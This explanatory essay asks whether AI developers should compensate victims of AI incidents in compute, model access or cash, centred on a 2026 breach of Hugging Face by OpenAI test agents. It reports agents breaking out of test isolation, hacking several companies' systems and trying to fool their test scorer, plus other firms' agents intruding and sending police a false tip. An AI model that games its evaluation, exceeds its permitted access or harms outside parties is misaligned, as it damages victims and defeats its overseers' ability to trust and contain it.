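# In-kind remedies after AI incidents and whether compute restitution strengthens defense

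## The Hugging Face breach and the request for compute instead of damages

An in-kind remedy is goods, services or access that the party responsible for a harm provides instead of money. For example, a builder who knocks down a neighbor's wall might rebuild it rather than pay for a mason. An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system harms people, property or computer systems. In-kind remedies are particularly applicable to these incidents because AI developers have resources that the defenders of computer systems want. They control large amounts of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which the industry measures in chip-hours or dollars of service. They have models that can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. They also employ people who attack systems with permission to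 find such flaws before somebody else does.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute for defensive work and for the records of what its models had done.

### The breach

The breach grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that restrain its public products and relied on isolation from the internet to contain them, but the isolation failed. The models were running as agents, which work through a task by choosing and carrying out one action after another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first commands that the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers to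 11 July, and their spread across the company's systems to the next day. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, also copied some private test data.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study one week of the activity. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the groups counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

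Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company had found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users see. The attack log held more than 17,000 events, which Delangue later told CBS News spanned four and a half days (*Transcript*, 2026). Staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After the safety filters of commercial AI services blocked their requests, they did much of the analysis with an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run.

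Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach when OpenAI learned of its own part in it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to Forlini, an internal alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on 19 July, investigators found the link on 20 July, and the company took responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore detected the intrusion, stopped it and begun paying for the clean-up before it knew whom to ask for compensation.

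The incident also affected parties other than Hugging Face. In a late July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They used two of the accounts in the attack and only read the contents of the others. In August, OpenAI also described agents taking control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI work. None of these intrusions approached the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but a payment to Hugging Face alone would leave out the owners of the affected accounts.

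### What Delangue asked for

Delangue posted his requests on X on 25 July, after meeting with OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the agent traces, the records of the agents' instructions, reasoning and actions, "so the entire research community can study what happened". He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defenses. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that he had asked for the resource OpenAI has most of.

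He wanted the traces because they show what the engineers asked for and what steps the agents then took, which lets an outsider tell a human mistake from a fault in the surrounding system or in the model itself. In the CBS News interview he also called for mandatory disclosure whenever an agent carries out a cyberattack. He wants defenders to have more capability because he thinks the danger is very powerful systems attacking very weak ones, and that wider access to AI, especially open-weight models, makes the two sides more equal.

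That argument also suits Hugging Face's business, which depends on hosting open models. The day after Delangue's post, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group based on the premise that defenders need models they can run themselves. Hugging Face was a founding member, and OpenAI did not belong. Delangue may still be right about defense, but he was asking a rival camp to provide compute for work that his own camp was promoting.

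When CNN asked Delangue on 31 July whether he would go to court if OpenAI did not pay, he answered "We don't want to" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said that AI needed more collaboration and fewer adversarial actions, and that a startup of about 200 people had neither the legal resources nor the will for a lawsuit. In the same interview, though, he called the attack a crime and said that the law must hold companies accountable for such mistakes. His point about resources has lost some force since September, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, with its 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients, for $12.9 billion (Fortune, 2026).

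People also disagreed about what kind of event this was. Delangue called it the first autonomous agent cyberattack, while some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. Carelessness is one of the most common grounds for making a company pay for the losses it causes, so human error does not support The Next Web's conclusion that a company that merely misconfigured a test owes an apology rather than a fund. Human error does weaken the claim made on behalf of everyone else, because one firm's mistake is a poor reason to equip a whole community against a new type of attacker. OpenAI's own findings partly support both views. The agents took dangerous actions that no human directed, but the company also had monitoring tools that it did not run on these tests. It estimates that the current version of those tools would have paged its security team more than a day before the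 models breached Hugging Face. A week after his post, Delangue himself compared the event to a dishwasher that floods because somebody put the wrong product in it.

### OpenAI's response

On the day of the post, OpenAI replied that the incident was unprecedented and that its review was still under way. By 27 July it had not agreed to either request. Four days later Delangue spoke of "good conversations" between the companies.

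OpenAI did give Hugging Face one thing in kind: admission to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, through which defenders can apply to use OpenAI's models for security work. This costs OpenAI little compared with $100 million. The program provides hosted access, meaning that the models run on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI decides what recipients may do with them.

OpenAI partly met the request for traces. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report and a shorter post with brief excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages. It also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including raw reasoning and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the two groups published a 91-page analysis. METR called this an excellent precedent for independent investigation. But OpenAI gave the transcripts to two selected groups, not to the "entire research community" named in Delangue's post,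 and Forlini pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. Delangue was then still asking for a legal duty to publish traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI made no public commitment on the compute. Its August post lists stricter isolation for research systems, a pause in some training, new alignment work and faster escalation of alerts. OpenAI also promised significantly more compute in the post, but for monitoring its own models. In September, it pledged $1 billion in subsidized access to its own cybersecurity service for utilities, local governments and other defenders with few resources. Delangue had proposed a different form of payment and a different channel. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports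 that later in September a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Neither company appears to have announced a deal on the $100 million, or a refusal.

OpenAI has reasons not to pay or release full traces. Payment would set a price for a type of accident that is likely to happen again, as The Next Web observed in July, and full traces would show competitors how OpenAI's systems behave with the safeguards down. No court or regulator had ordered it to do either.

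### How AI incidents usually end

It is fairly common for a developer to admit the harm, explain it, promise to do better and pay the victim little. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) traced what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers maintain, mostly from news reports. Something tangible had happened afterwards in 671 cases, and they used a random sample of 200 of these to build a taxonomy of responses with four goals. They then applied it to the whole collection with the help of a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. An incident can count under several goals.

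| Goal | Responses that count | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry; statements by the party responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Fines, prosecutions and dismissals; compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Design changes; recalls and shutdowns; new laws or company policies | 28% |

The most common single response was a statement from the party responsible, in 541 cases. Compensation to those harmed appeared in 65 cases, or about 6%. The 15% figure for remedy therefore overstates how often victims were compensated, because much of it consists of fines, which generally go to public bodies. Xiao and colleagues define compensation to include material as well as monetary remedies, so a grant of compute would qualify. However, all the examples they describe are monetary, including $2.5 million that the delivery company DoorDash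 paid to settle a class action over tips.

These percentages are rough. The model's judgments about responses matched those of human coders 87% of the time, and a 13% error rate is large relative to a category that appears in 6% of cases. Private settlements rarely reach the news, so the true share of victims who received something may be higher. Many of the lawsuits had not finished when the study closed. The cases also differ from the Hugging Face breach, since they typically involve individuals harmed by a facial recognition system, a chatbot or a deepfake, few of whom have a security team or access to national media. Even so, the data don't seem to show that victims of AI incidents can expect payment in any form.

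### Damages, penalties and restitution

The compute request does not closely match any of the law's standard responses to harm. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the injured party. Compensatory damages, the usual type, aim to put that party where it would have been without the harm. In one of the cases that Xiao and colleagues collected, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for reputational damage caused by its autocomplete suggestions. A penalty is also money, but it normally goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter.

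Courts can also issue injunctions, which order a party to do something or to stop doing it. A consent decree is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as its own order. Regulators use a similar tool called a consent order. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, the US Federal Trade Commission secured a 20-year consent order against Facebook and a $5 billion fine.

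If Hugging Face had sued for damages, it would have had to prove its own losses: round-the-clock staff time, forensic specialists, rebuilt machines, and disruption to its service. Delangue presented the $100 million as the budget for something new, not as the sum of those costs.

"Restitution" seems a better word for this, but it has two legal meanings. In private law, a defendant who makes restitution gives back what it gained at the other party's expense, even if the other party lost less. In criminal sentencing, especially in the United States, restitution usually means that the offender repays the victim's losses.

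A claim based on OpenAI's gains would be weak, because OpenAI says the agents' work on Hugging Face did not improve their test scores. Any savings from inadequate monitoring could count as a gain, but they are hard to estimate and have no evident connection to the $100 million figure. A claim based on losses would belong to Hugging Face and perhaps to the owners of the other accounts, yet most of the benefit of the compute would go to members of a community who lost nothing in the breach. The term "compute restitution", meaning defensive compute supplied by the developer responsible for an incident, is therefore a description rather than an established legal category. In effect, the request is closer to a penalty for a public purpose, except that no public authority set the amount and none would supervise the spending.

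### Who could receive the payment, and in what form

Novak described the $100 million as compute for the company, but Delangue said it was for the community. The justification for the payment depends on who would benefit. Compute for Hugging Face would repair a wrong done to it. Compute for other likely victims, such as platforms that also run code and data from strangers, would address a risk that OpenAI's agents exposed but, in most cases, did not turn into a loss. Paying for defenses that anyone can use would benefit the public at large, and justifying that needs a broader argument about what developers of dangerous systems owe everyone.

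A developer could offer any of the recipients compute, model access, or red-team time. Red-team time is hours of work by skilled testers who, with permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| | The victim | Other likely victims | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip-hours for Hugging Face's own detection and forensic work | A shared pool for platforms that run strangers' code | Grants to anyone who builds open defensive tools |
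| Model access | Hugging Face's place in OpenAI's trusted access program | Cheap or early access for companies that face the same attacks | A defensive model with open weights |
| Red-team time | Tests of Hugging Face's systems | Testers on loan to smaller hosting services | Tests of free software that many people depend on |

Compute gives the most freedom to the recipient, who can run any model on it, including one from the provider's competitors, but it is useless to an organization without engineers to use it. Model access requires less equipment from the recipient, though the provider can withdraw it if the model is hosted. Red-team time supplies skill as well as tools, though a tester's report protects nobody until someone writes and installs a software fix. Delangue asked for compute for a wide community, but as far as is known, Hugging Face received model access for its own use.

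## The case for paying in defensive capability

In his post of 25 July, which the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reproduced, Delangue labeled his request for compute "More capabilities for defenders". TechSpot read it as an attempt to treat the breach as a problem for the whole field instead of one company's failure. The case for compensation in compute combines several arguments with different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

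### Harm beyond the victim

A breach at one company is evidence that others are vulnerable too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this point in *The Defender's Window*, an essay published a few weeks after the attack. He wrote that OpenAI's agents had combined previously unknown flaws with leaked credentials, and that the accumulated shortcuts in every company's software hide significant weaknesses. He had also asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, which is very simple. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, though he thought many of them probably weren't exploitable on their own.

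If such weaknesses are common, compensating Hugging Face leaves everybody else as exposed as before. The danger also extends beyond OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed its records after the breach and found three unrelated cases of its own AI doing the same thing.

The argument needs a moral premise as well as this factual one. OpenAI's agents exposed weaknesses at other companies but did not create them, and a driver who hits one pedestrian does not normally pay for crossings across town. Supporters can answer that developers create part of the danger, because they build the capability that attackers later use. Brockman wrote that open-weight models now trail the best models in cyber capability by only a few months. But that answer applies to every leading developer, including those that have had no accident, so it seems to support a levy on all of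 them better than a payment by whichever one is caught first.

### Symmetry or a large advantage

Delangue wants the payment to buy capability because he thinks the world is usually safer when attackers and defenders are more "symmetric". When CBS News asked him about a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, he replied that the recent incidents had involved unreleased models. His reply is a good argument against relying on release limits, but a weaker argument against a power to stop models during development.

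Brockman, hoping for more than symmetry, told journalists in July that the world should strive for defenders to be able to spend "10 times as much compute" securing software as anyone else (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face…*). One reason to want such a margin is that a defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. A fixed sum changes the ratio most where defenders have spent least, so both men's aims favor small organizations over large ones.

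Neither Brockman's essay nor OpenAI's earlier policy paper proposes a remedy for wrongdoing. Brockman asks AI labs, security vendors and others to share findings, fixes and working methods. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), released in April, three months before the breach, sets out a five-part plan: wider access to defensive models, coordination with government and industry, protection of the models themselves, monitoring of how people use them, and tools for ordinary users. OpenAI offers all this as good policy and good business, and does not discuss what a developer owes after causing harm. Both documents support the premise that defenders need more capability, but they also make it harder to distinguish a remedy from something OpenAI already intended to provide.

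### What cash may not buy quickly

A developer has computing capacity, restricted models, and knowledge of what its agents did, all of which a victim compensated in cash might struggle to obtain. The argument from scarcity is much stronger for some of these than for others.

The case for paying in kind is weakest for compute, because cloud companies sell it. Brockman himself told the July roundtable that businesses wanting to run open models generally have to buy cloud capacity, and that all models run on the same hardware. Cash would therefore work as well, unless chips are so scarce that new buyers have to wait. Cash would also let recipients choose their supplier. That matters to Delangue, who wanted the community to build defenses with "the best open and closed models", according to The Next Web.

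For restricted models, permission is harder to get than money. OpenAI sorts applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber program into tiers according to trust, need and the number of people they can protect, and it vets them more strictly as the models become more permissive. *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out OpenAI's terms for US governments. Every verified government body gets Daybreak Blue, a service for common defensive work, at half price. Daybreak Red, which covers advanced vulnerability research and the testing of attacks, requires a separate request and costs the full commercial rate. A victim that had received damages could afford that rate and still be refused access. The developer can grant access at little cost to itself, which makes it attractive to bargain for.

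Hugging Face could not buy knowledge of the agents' behavior elsewhere at any price, because only OpenAI had the complete agent traces. This is the best example of something that money cannot replace, but it supports disclosure. It gives no reason to prefer compute to cash for the rest of the payment.

### Defenders with small budgets

Many organizations whose failure would hurt large numbers of people have little to spend on security. Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Maintainers of free, open-source software have a related problem. A flaw in a popular library can endanger thousands of products, but each company that uses the library has an incentive to let others pay for the repair. Money or services provided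 as a remedy after an AI incident could fill such gaps.

In its April plan, OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to operate advanced cyber models directly, and proposed to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that run security for others. In September, OpenAI wrote that access is useful only with training and support, and announced a trial offering all three to state and local defenders. A water utility with no security engineer probably needs several weeks of an engineer's time more than it needs chip-hours. That still favors payment in kind, but in skilled labor rather than the compute that Delangue requested.

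Small budgets also do not explain why the developer responsible for a particular incident should pay, since taxpayers or foundations could provide the money. An incident gives the underfunded organizations a payer with an obligation, which they otherwise struggle to find, but that obligation has to rest on the argument about wider harm.

### Speed

Contested lawsuits often take years, while a developer can open an account for a defender in a day. If Brockman's estimate of how closely open models trail the best models is right, attackers will have today's best capabilities within months, and compensation that arrives after a trial and an appeal will come too late to help defenders prepare.

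OpenAI has shown it can move quickly. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code and settings, write software patches to remove vulnerabilities, and confirm that the patches worked, while the water systems kept running. It announced its $1 billion program on 3 September, 40 days after Delangue's post, and aimed for defenders to use the full amount within six months.

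However, OpenAI volunteered both offers, and neither settled a claim. They came quickly because the company was willing to make them. A developer that agrees to pay cash can transfer it just as fast, and claimants would still have to sue one that refuses to provide compute. An in-kind remedy is quicker than litigation only if developers will agree to it when they would have fought a demand for money.

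### What a developer will agree to

Both sides may prefer compute to cash because compute usually costs its owner less than its list price, so a developer can offer more of it at the same expense. Suppose OpenAI could supply compute with a list price of $100 million for $40 million, and the recipients would have been willing to pay $70 million for it. They would do better with the compute than with a $40 million check, and OpenAI would be no worse off. If they would have paid only $30 million, both sides should prefer cash. In general, payment in kind creates a gain to share when the recipients value it at more than it costs to provide.

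These figures are only illustrative, and the real cost depends heavily on how busy the chips are. Spare capacity costs little beyond electricity, but when every chip is in use, giving compute away means turning down paying customers, and the cost approaches the list price.

A developer may also benefit from what it gives. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. Utilities and banks that build their security work around those products may keep paying for them after the credit runs out. Forlini noted that even OpenAI's public account of the breach ended with an invitation to apply for its defensive program.

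OpenAI's conduct gives the argument some support. It committed ten times Delangue's figure to a program that it designed, runs and can profit from, but has made no public commitment to provide the compute he wanted. This suggests that developers give generously in kind when they control the terms. It doesn't show that they will concede more to a claimant. Conditions that make a gift easy to give, such as tying it to the giver's products, may also make it worth less to the recipient.

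### What economists say about transfers in kind

Economists generally presume that cash is better than in-kind aid. Recipients can use cash to buy what a program would have provided or something else, so they are at least as well off. *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2008) reviews explanations for why governments nevertheless provide so much help as medical care, schooling, housing and food. The paper is about public aid, whereas a victim has a claim against the party that caused the harm, so its findings apply more naturally to payments for third parties than to compensation for the victim.

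Payment in kind changes what recipients do only if they would have chosen less of the good with cash in hand. A family that would have bought more food than its food stamps cover can spend the money it saves on other things, so the stamps are as good as cash. Similarly, a company that already spends $2 million a year on compute can accept a $1 million compute grant and move $1 million of its own money to marketing. The payer would also need to bar resale, since goods that people can freely resell are effectively cash. A monitored account on a hosted model would be fairly hard to resell, but a recipient could easily divert unrestricted chip-hours to other work.

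One reason to give goods instead of cash is targeting. When a government offers cash to the needy, everyone has a reason to claim to be needy, but a good that appeals mainly to the intended recipients sorts applicants without much checking. This argument applies well to security testing, which is of little use to anyone who does not want a system tested, but poorly to general compute, which almost any AI company would like to have. In *Why In-Kind Benefits?*, a VoxEU summary for general readers, Currie and Gahvari also warn that large programs still spend heavily on checking eligibility and that burdensome conditions can drive away people who deserve help. A small utility with nobody to fill in an application could easily be excluded.

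The paternalistic argument for paying in kind is that recipients would spend cash badly. This is an awkward reason for a remedy because it would let a wrongdoer decide what its victim needs. Delangue's request doesn't depend on this argument, since he chose compute himself. The argument is stronger when third parties are affected. For example, a utility's board might spend unrestricted money on pipes instead of security, and outsiders who depend on the utility's computers might object.

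That objection leads to the explanation that carries over best, which is that one person's choices affect others. Currie and Gahvari give a numerical example with a poor group and a rich group that benefits when the poor consume more of a certain good. Suppose the good is security, the poor party is a software maintainer with 100 units of money, and the rich party is a company that uses the software. The maintainer cares equally about security and everything else. If the company gives 125 units in cash, the maintainer has 225 and spends half, or 112.5, on security. If the company instead provides 125 units' worth of security work, at the same cost to itself, the maintainer has 125 of security and still has 100 for other things. The maintainer would have preferred the cash, but in the example the in-kind transfer produces the best result for the two together, and no cash transfer can reproduce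 it. The advantage of the in-kind transfer over cash grows as the benefit to outsiders grows.

Some of the other explanations partly apply. A government can lower the price of a good by adding to its supply. Similarly, a developer that lent out its own testers could avoid bidding up the price of scarce specialists, provided the testers would not otherwise have been doing equally useful work. In-kind programs can also persist for political reasons. When reformers in the United States proposed replacing food stamps with cash, farm interests joined advocates for the poor in resisting the change. Developers that hope to gain customers may likewise keep defensive programs alive, but a program's survival would not show that it works. Economists have also justified public services by their effect on the supply of labor, but that argument has no clear counterpart here.

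### The factual claims behind the view

All the arguments for paying in capability assume that additional capability reduces successful attacks, even after attackers adopt the same tools. Without that, speed and generosity are beside the point. Particular arguments also require some of the following to be true:

- Other organizations share the weaknesses that an incident exposes and will still have them when help arrives.
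- The recipients lack compute or access to models more than they lack people who can use them and install fixes.
- The developer provides more than it would have provided without the incident.
- The recipients value the payment at more than it costs the developer.
- Developers agree to provide capability, and deliver it, in cases where they would have resisted paying cash.

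## The case for paying in money

Cash depends on fewer of these assumptions. To claim compensatory damages, Hugging Face would only have to prove its own losses. It would not have to show that extra compute helps defenders more than attackers, or that OpenAI was giving more than it had already planned to give.

A victim can also spend cash on what it most needs, which may not be what the developer can spare. In July, Hugging Face needed staff around the clock, outside forensic specialists and a model that would not refuse to analyze an attack. Compute would have helped only with the model. A victim that wants to sue also needs money to pay lawyers. Cash doesn't tie the victim to the company that harmed it, either. If Hugging Face used OpenAI's hosted models to repair its defenses, it would send details of its weak points to the company whose agents had just exploited them.

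Everyone involved also knows what cash is worth. A judge can compare a $2.5 million settlement in one case with a $5 million settlement in another. The value of $5 million in credits depends on the prices the provider sets and whether the recipient can use them before they expire.

### How liability deters

Damages also influence developers that have not yet had an accident. Suppose that a failed test does harm H to outsiders, and that the developer has to pay with probability p, which is below 1 because victims may not trace the attack, sue or win in court. If the developer pays D whenever it has to pay, its expected payment per accident is p × D. For this to equal the harm, D must be H/p. Legal scholars call this the multiplier principle.

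For example, suppose a developer is about to test how well its agents can hack, and there is a 10% chance that they will escape and do $10 million of damage. Better isolation would cost $600,000 and cut that chance to 2%. This lowers the expected harm by $800,000, so the isolation is worth buying. But suppose the developer pays for only half of the accidents it causes. The table shows how much isolation then saves the developer in expected payments.

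| What the developer pays when liable | Cost to the developer | Saving from isolation | Does it buy isolation for $600,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in cash (H) | $10 million | $400,000 | No |
| $20 million in cash (H/p) | $20 million | $800,000 | Yes |
| $20 million in compute | $8 million | $320,000 | No |
| $50 million in compute | $20 million | $800,000 | Yes |

The compute rows assume that compute costs its owner 40% of the list price. A payment that costs the payer less than its stated value deters less than the same amount in cash, and here the difference is enough to change the developer's decision. A court could correct for this by demanding $50 million of compute, but unlike with a cash payment, it would need to know the developer's real costs, which the developer has an incentive to overstate.

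For accidents like July's, p is probably well below one. Slabe (2026) noted in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic overlooked its own three intrusions at the time. Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that another Anthropic agent had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that the company told the authorities only months later. Victims cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about, and those who do sue may lose. Haykel (2025) noted in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the makers of self-driving vehicles had escaped liability in most cases. In August 2025, a US jury for the first time held one of them liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

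The size of p matters because, as Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages*, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. For OpenAI, that chance should be measured from when it set up the test, and it includes the chance that a victim would never identify the attacker or would decide not to sue. OpenAI's admission of responsibility within days therefore doesn't by itself show that ordinary damages would be enough. If Hugging Face lost a hypothetical $10 million and developers pay for one such accident in ten, the right deterrent would be $100 million.

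H/p is only a starting point, however. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) compares several ways of setting penalties and finds that under some of them the best penalty differs from H/p. One complication is that extra care may also make a court less likely to hold the developer liable, which gives the developer another reason to be careful. A developer that expects to pay several times the harm after reporting an accident also has more reason to hide it. A smaller multiplier for developers that report promptly would reduce this problem.

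Precautions can be expensive enough for these calculations to matter. OpenAI said its new security controls would add an average of 20% to the compute needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Accidents also cost the developer money, even if nobody sues. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of OpenAI's compute.

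### Strict liability

Under negligence, the usual rule in US law, a victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For some very dangerous activities, courts apply strict liability instead. A company that blasts with dynamite, for example, must pay for damage from flying rubble however careful it was. Applying strict liability to AI would raise p, because victims would no longer need to prove that someone made a mistake inside a laboratory they cannot observe.

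Porcaro (2026) made the case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. He argued that when developers describe their models as increasingly good at hacking and their safeguards as imperfect, they are describing a risk that care cannot remove. He suggested that a victim might recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it.

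After the July 2026 incident, this strict liability rule would have required OpenAI to pay the proven losses of Hugging Face and of the owners of the other accounts OpenAI's agents entered, whether or not an engineer had misconfigured the test. OpenAI would have owed $100 million only if the losses were that high. Hugging Face might not have needed the rule, because OpenAI's admission about its unused monitoring tools is the kind of evidence needed to prove negligence. Strict liability would help victims more when the developer publishes less.

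As Porcaro acknowledged, the main legal obstacle is that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of physical harm. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo said that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Legislation could change that, but not every proposal would cover July's breach. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, applies strict liability to the most powerful systems only if they cause catastrophic harm. Kahn also warned that strict liability could curtail open-source AI development, which would be awkward for Hugging Face because it relies on open models.

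### Punitive damages for near misses

Even strict liability does not deter the worst disasters. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a developer whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid all the claims, so any harm beyond that point would cost it nothing more.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge developers for these risks earlier, by adding punitive damages in near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have gone much worse. In an essay for general readers, *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of an AI that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Participants who suffer side effects would receive compensation for their injuries, plus a share of the expected cost of the disasters the developer had risked.

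Weil calculates the share S that one plaintiff receives as

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from disasters so large that no one could collect damages for them. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the ordinary harm that the developer could have expected its system to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across the ordinary harms.

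In a podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil imagined a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, a figure that US regulators use, N is $1 billion. Suppose the plaintiff lost $10 million of an expected $100 million in ordinary harm, and that E<sub>P</sub> is half the average. The plaintiff would receive $50 million ($1 billion × 0.1 × 0.5) on top of the $10 million. Without the E<sub>P</sub> term, developers could save money by preventing the small, visible accidents without reducing the risk of disaster. Weil acknowledges this danger in his summary of the article, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*.

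The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are 1,000 near misses for each disaster, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. That is roughly the cost of a million deaths at the value regulators place on a life. With 10 near misses per disaster, the limit would be $100 billion.

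The July attack resembles the cases Weil had in mind. OpenAI's August account called it a "warning shot", which is also Weil's term for a near miss. Under his proposal, a jury would have had to estimate the risk of disaster that OpenAI should have recognized when it began the test. OpenAI could have called experts to testify that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and Hugging Face could have called others to stress that hundreds of agents had joined an attack nobody ordered. The last term of the formula would probably have favored Hugging Face, since the isolation and monitoring that might have protected it would also help contain a more dangerous model. Juries' estimates of N could have differed enormously. Weil thinks that is tolerable as long as the estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

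No US court could easily make such an award today. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their ratio to compensatory damages, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

### Shared liability among developers

Another way to deal with damages that would bankrupt a developer is to make its competitors pay the remainder. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, modeled this on the state funds that protect US policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from factors such as its compute, model size and AI revenue. This would give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. In the simplest version, the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has exhausted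 its own funds, so that it cannot take risks with their money.

After July 2026, this would have required nothing of anyone else, because OpenAI could pay for the damage itself. Any benefit would have come earlier, if rivals had pressed OpenAI about how it isolated its tests. They probably would not have known what to ask, since Anthropic and Meta later disclosed intrusions by their own models.

### Objections to money, and a cash fund

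Compensating Hugging Face and deterring the next accident would not fix the software of the thousands of other organizations that may have similar weaknesses. Weil concedes that liability is a poor way to fund public goods, such as safety research, because whoever produces them captures little of the benefit. Those who build free defensive tools also capture little of the benefit.

Some victims are also too small to sue, as Delangue suggested Hugging Face was. Larger awards would make more lawsuits worthwhile. A no-fault scheme, as Haykel describes it, could instead pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. In October, the White House ordered leading AI companies to disclose incidents involving rogue agents and help the affected organizations repair the damage, Kahn reported. That help is an in-kind remedy that victims don't have to sue for.

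When a government brings the case, the victims may receive nothing. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, but any resulting fines could go into general state budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) warns that such money will "disappear into general treasuries". It also notes that Facebook's share price rose after its $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which later tried to reopen the case over alleged new violations. This may mean that fines do not deter very large companies, or only that this fine was far below H/p. Polinsky and Shavell also worry that shareholders and customers often bear a corporation's punitive damages while the employees at fault escape. The same concern applies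 to a payment in compute.

A cash fund for defenders would answer most of these objections. The developer would pay into the fund, and independent trustees would make grants to software maintainers, small utilities and hosting platforms. Recipients would not need to have suffered a loss or filed a lawsuit, and they could hire engineers, pay testers or rent compute from any supplier. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for settlements with technology companies, with the money going to consumer education, independent researchers and investigators. Weil discusses diverting part of punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would require legislation. The amounts could be large. In August, Meta agreed to a settlement of nearly $17 billion with a group of states over child safety (Bond, 2026, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*). One percent of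 that would exceed what Delangue requested.

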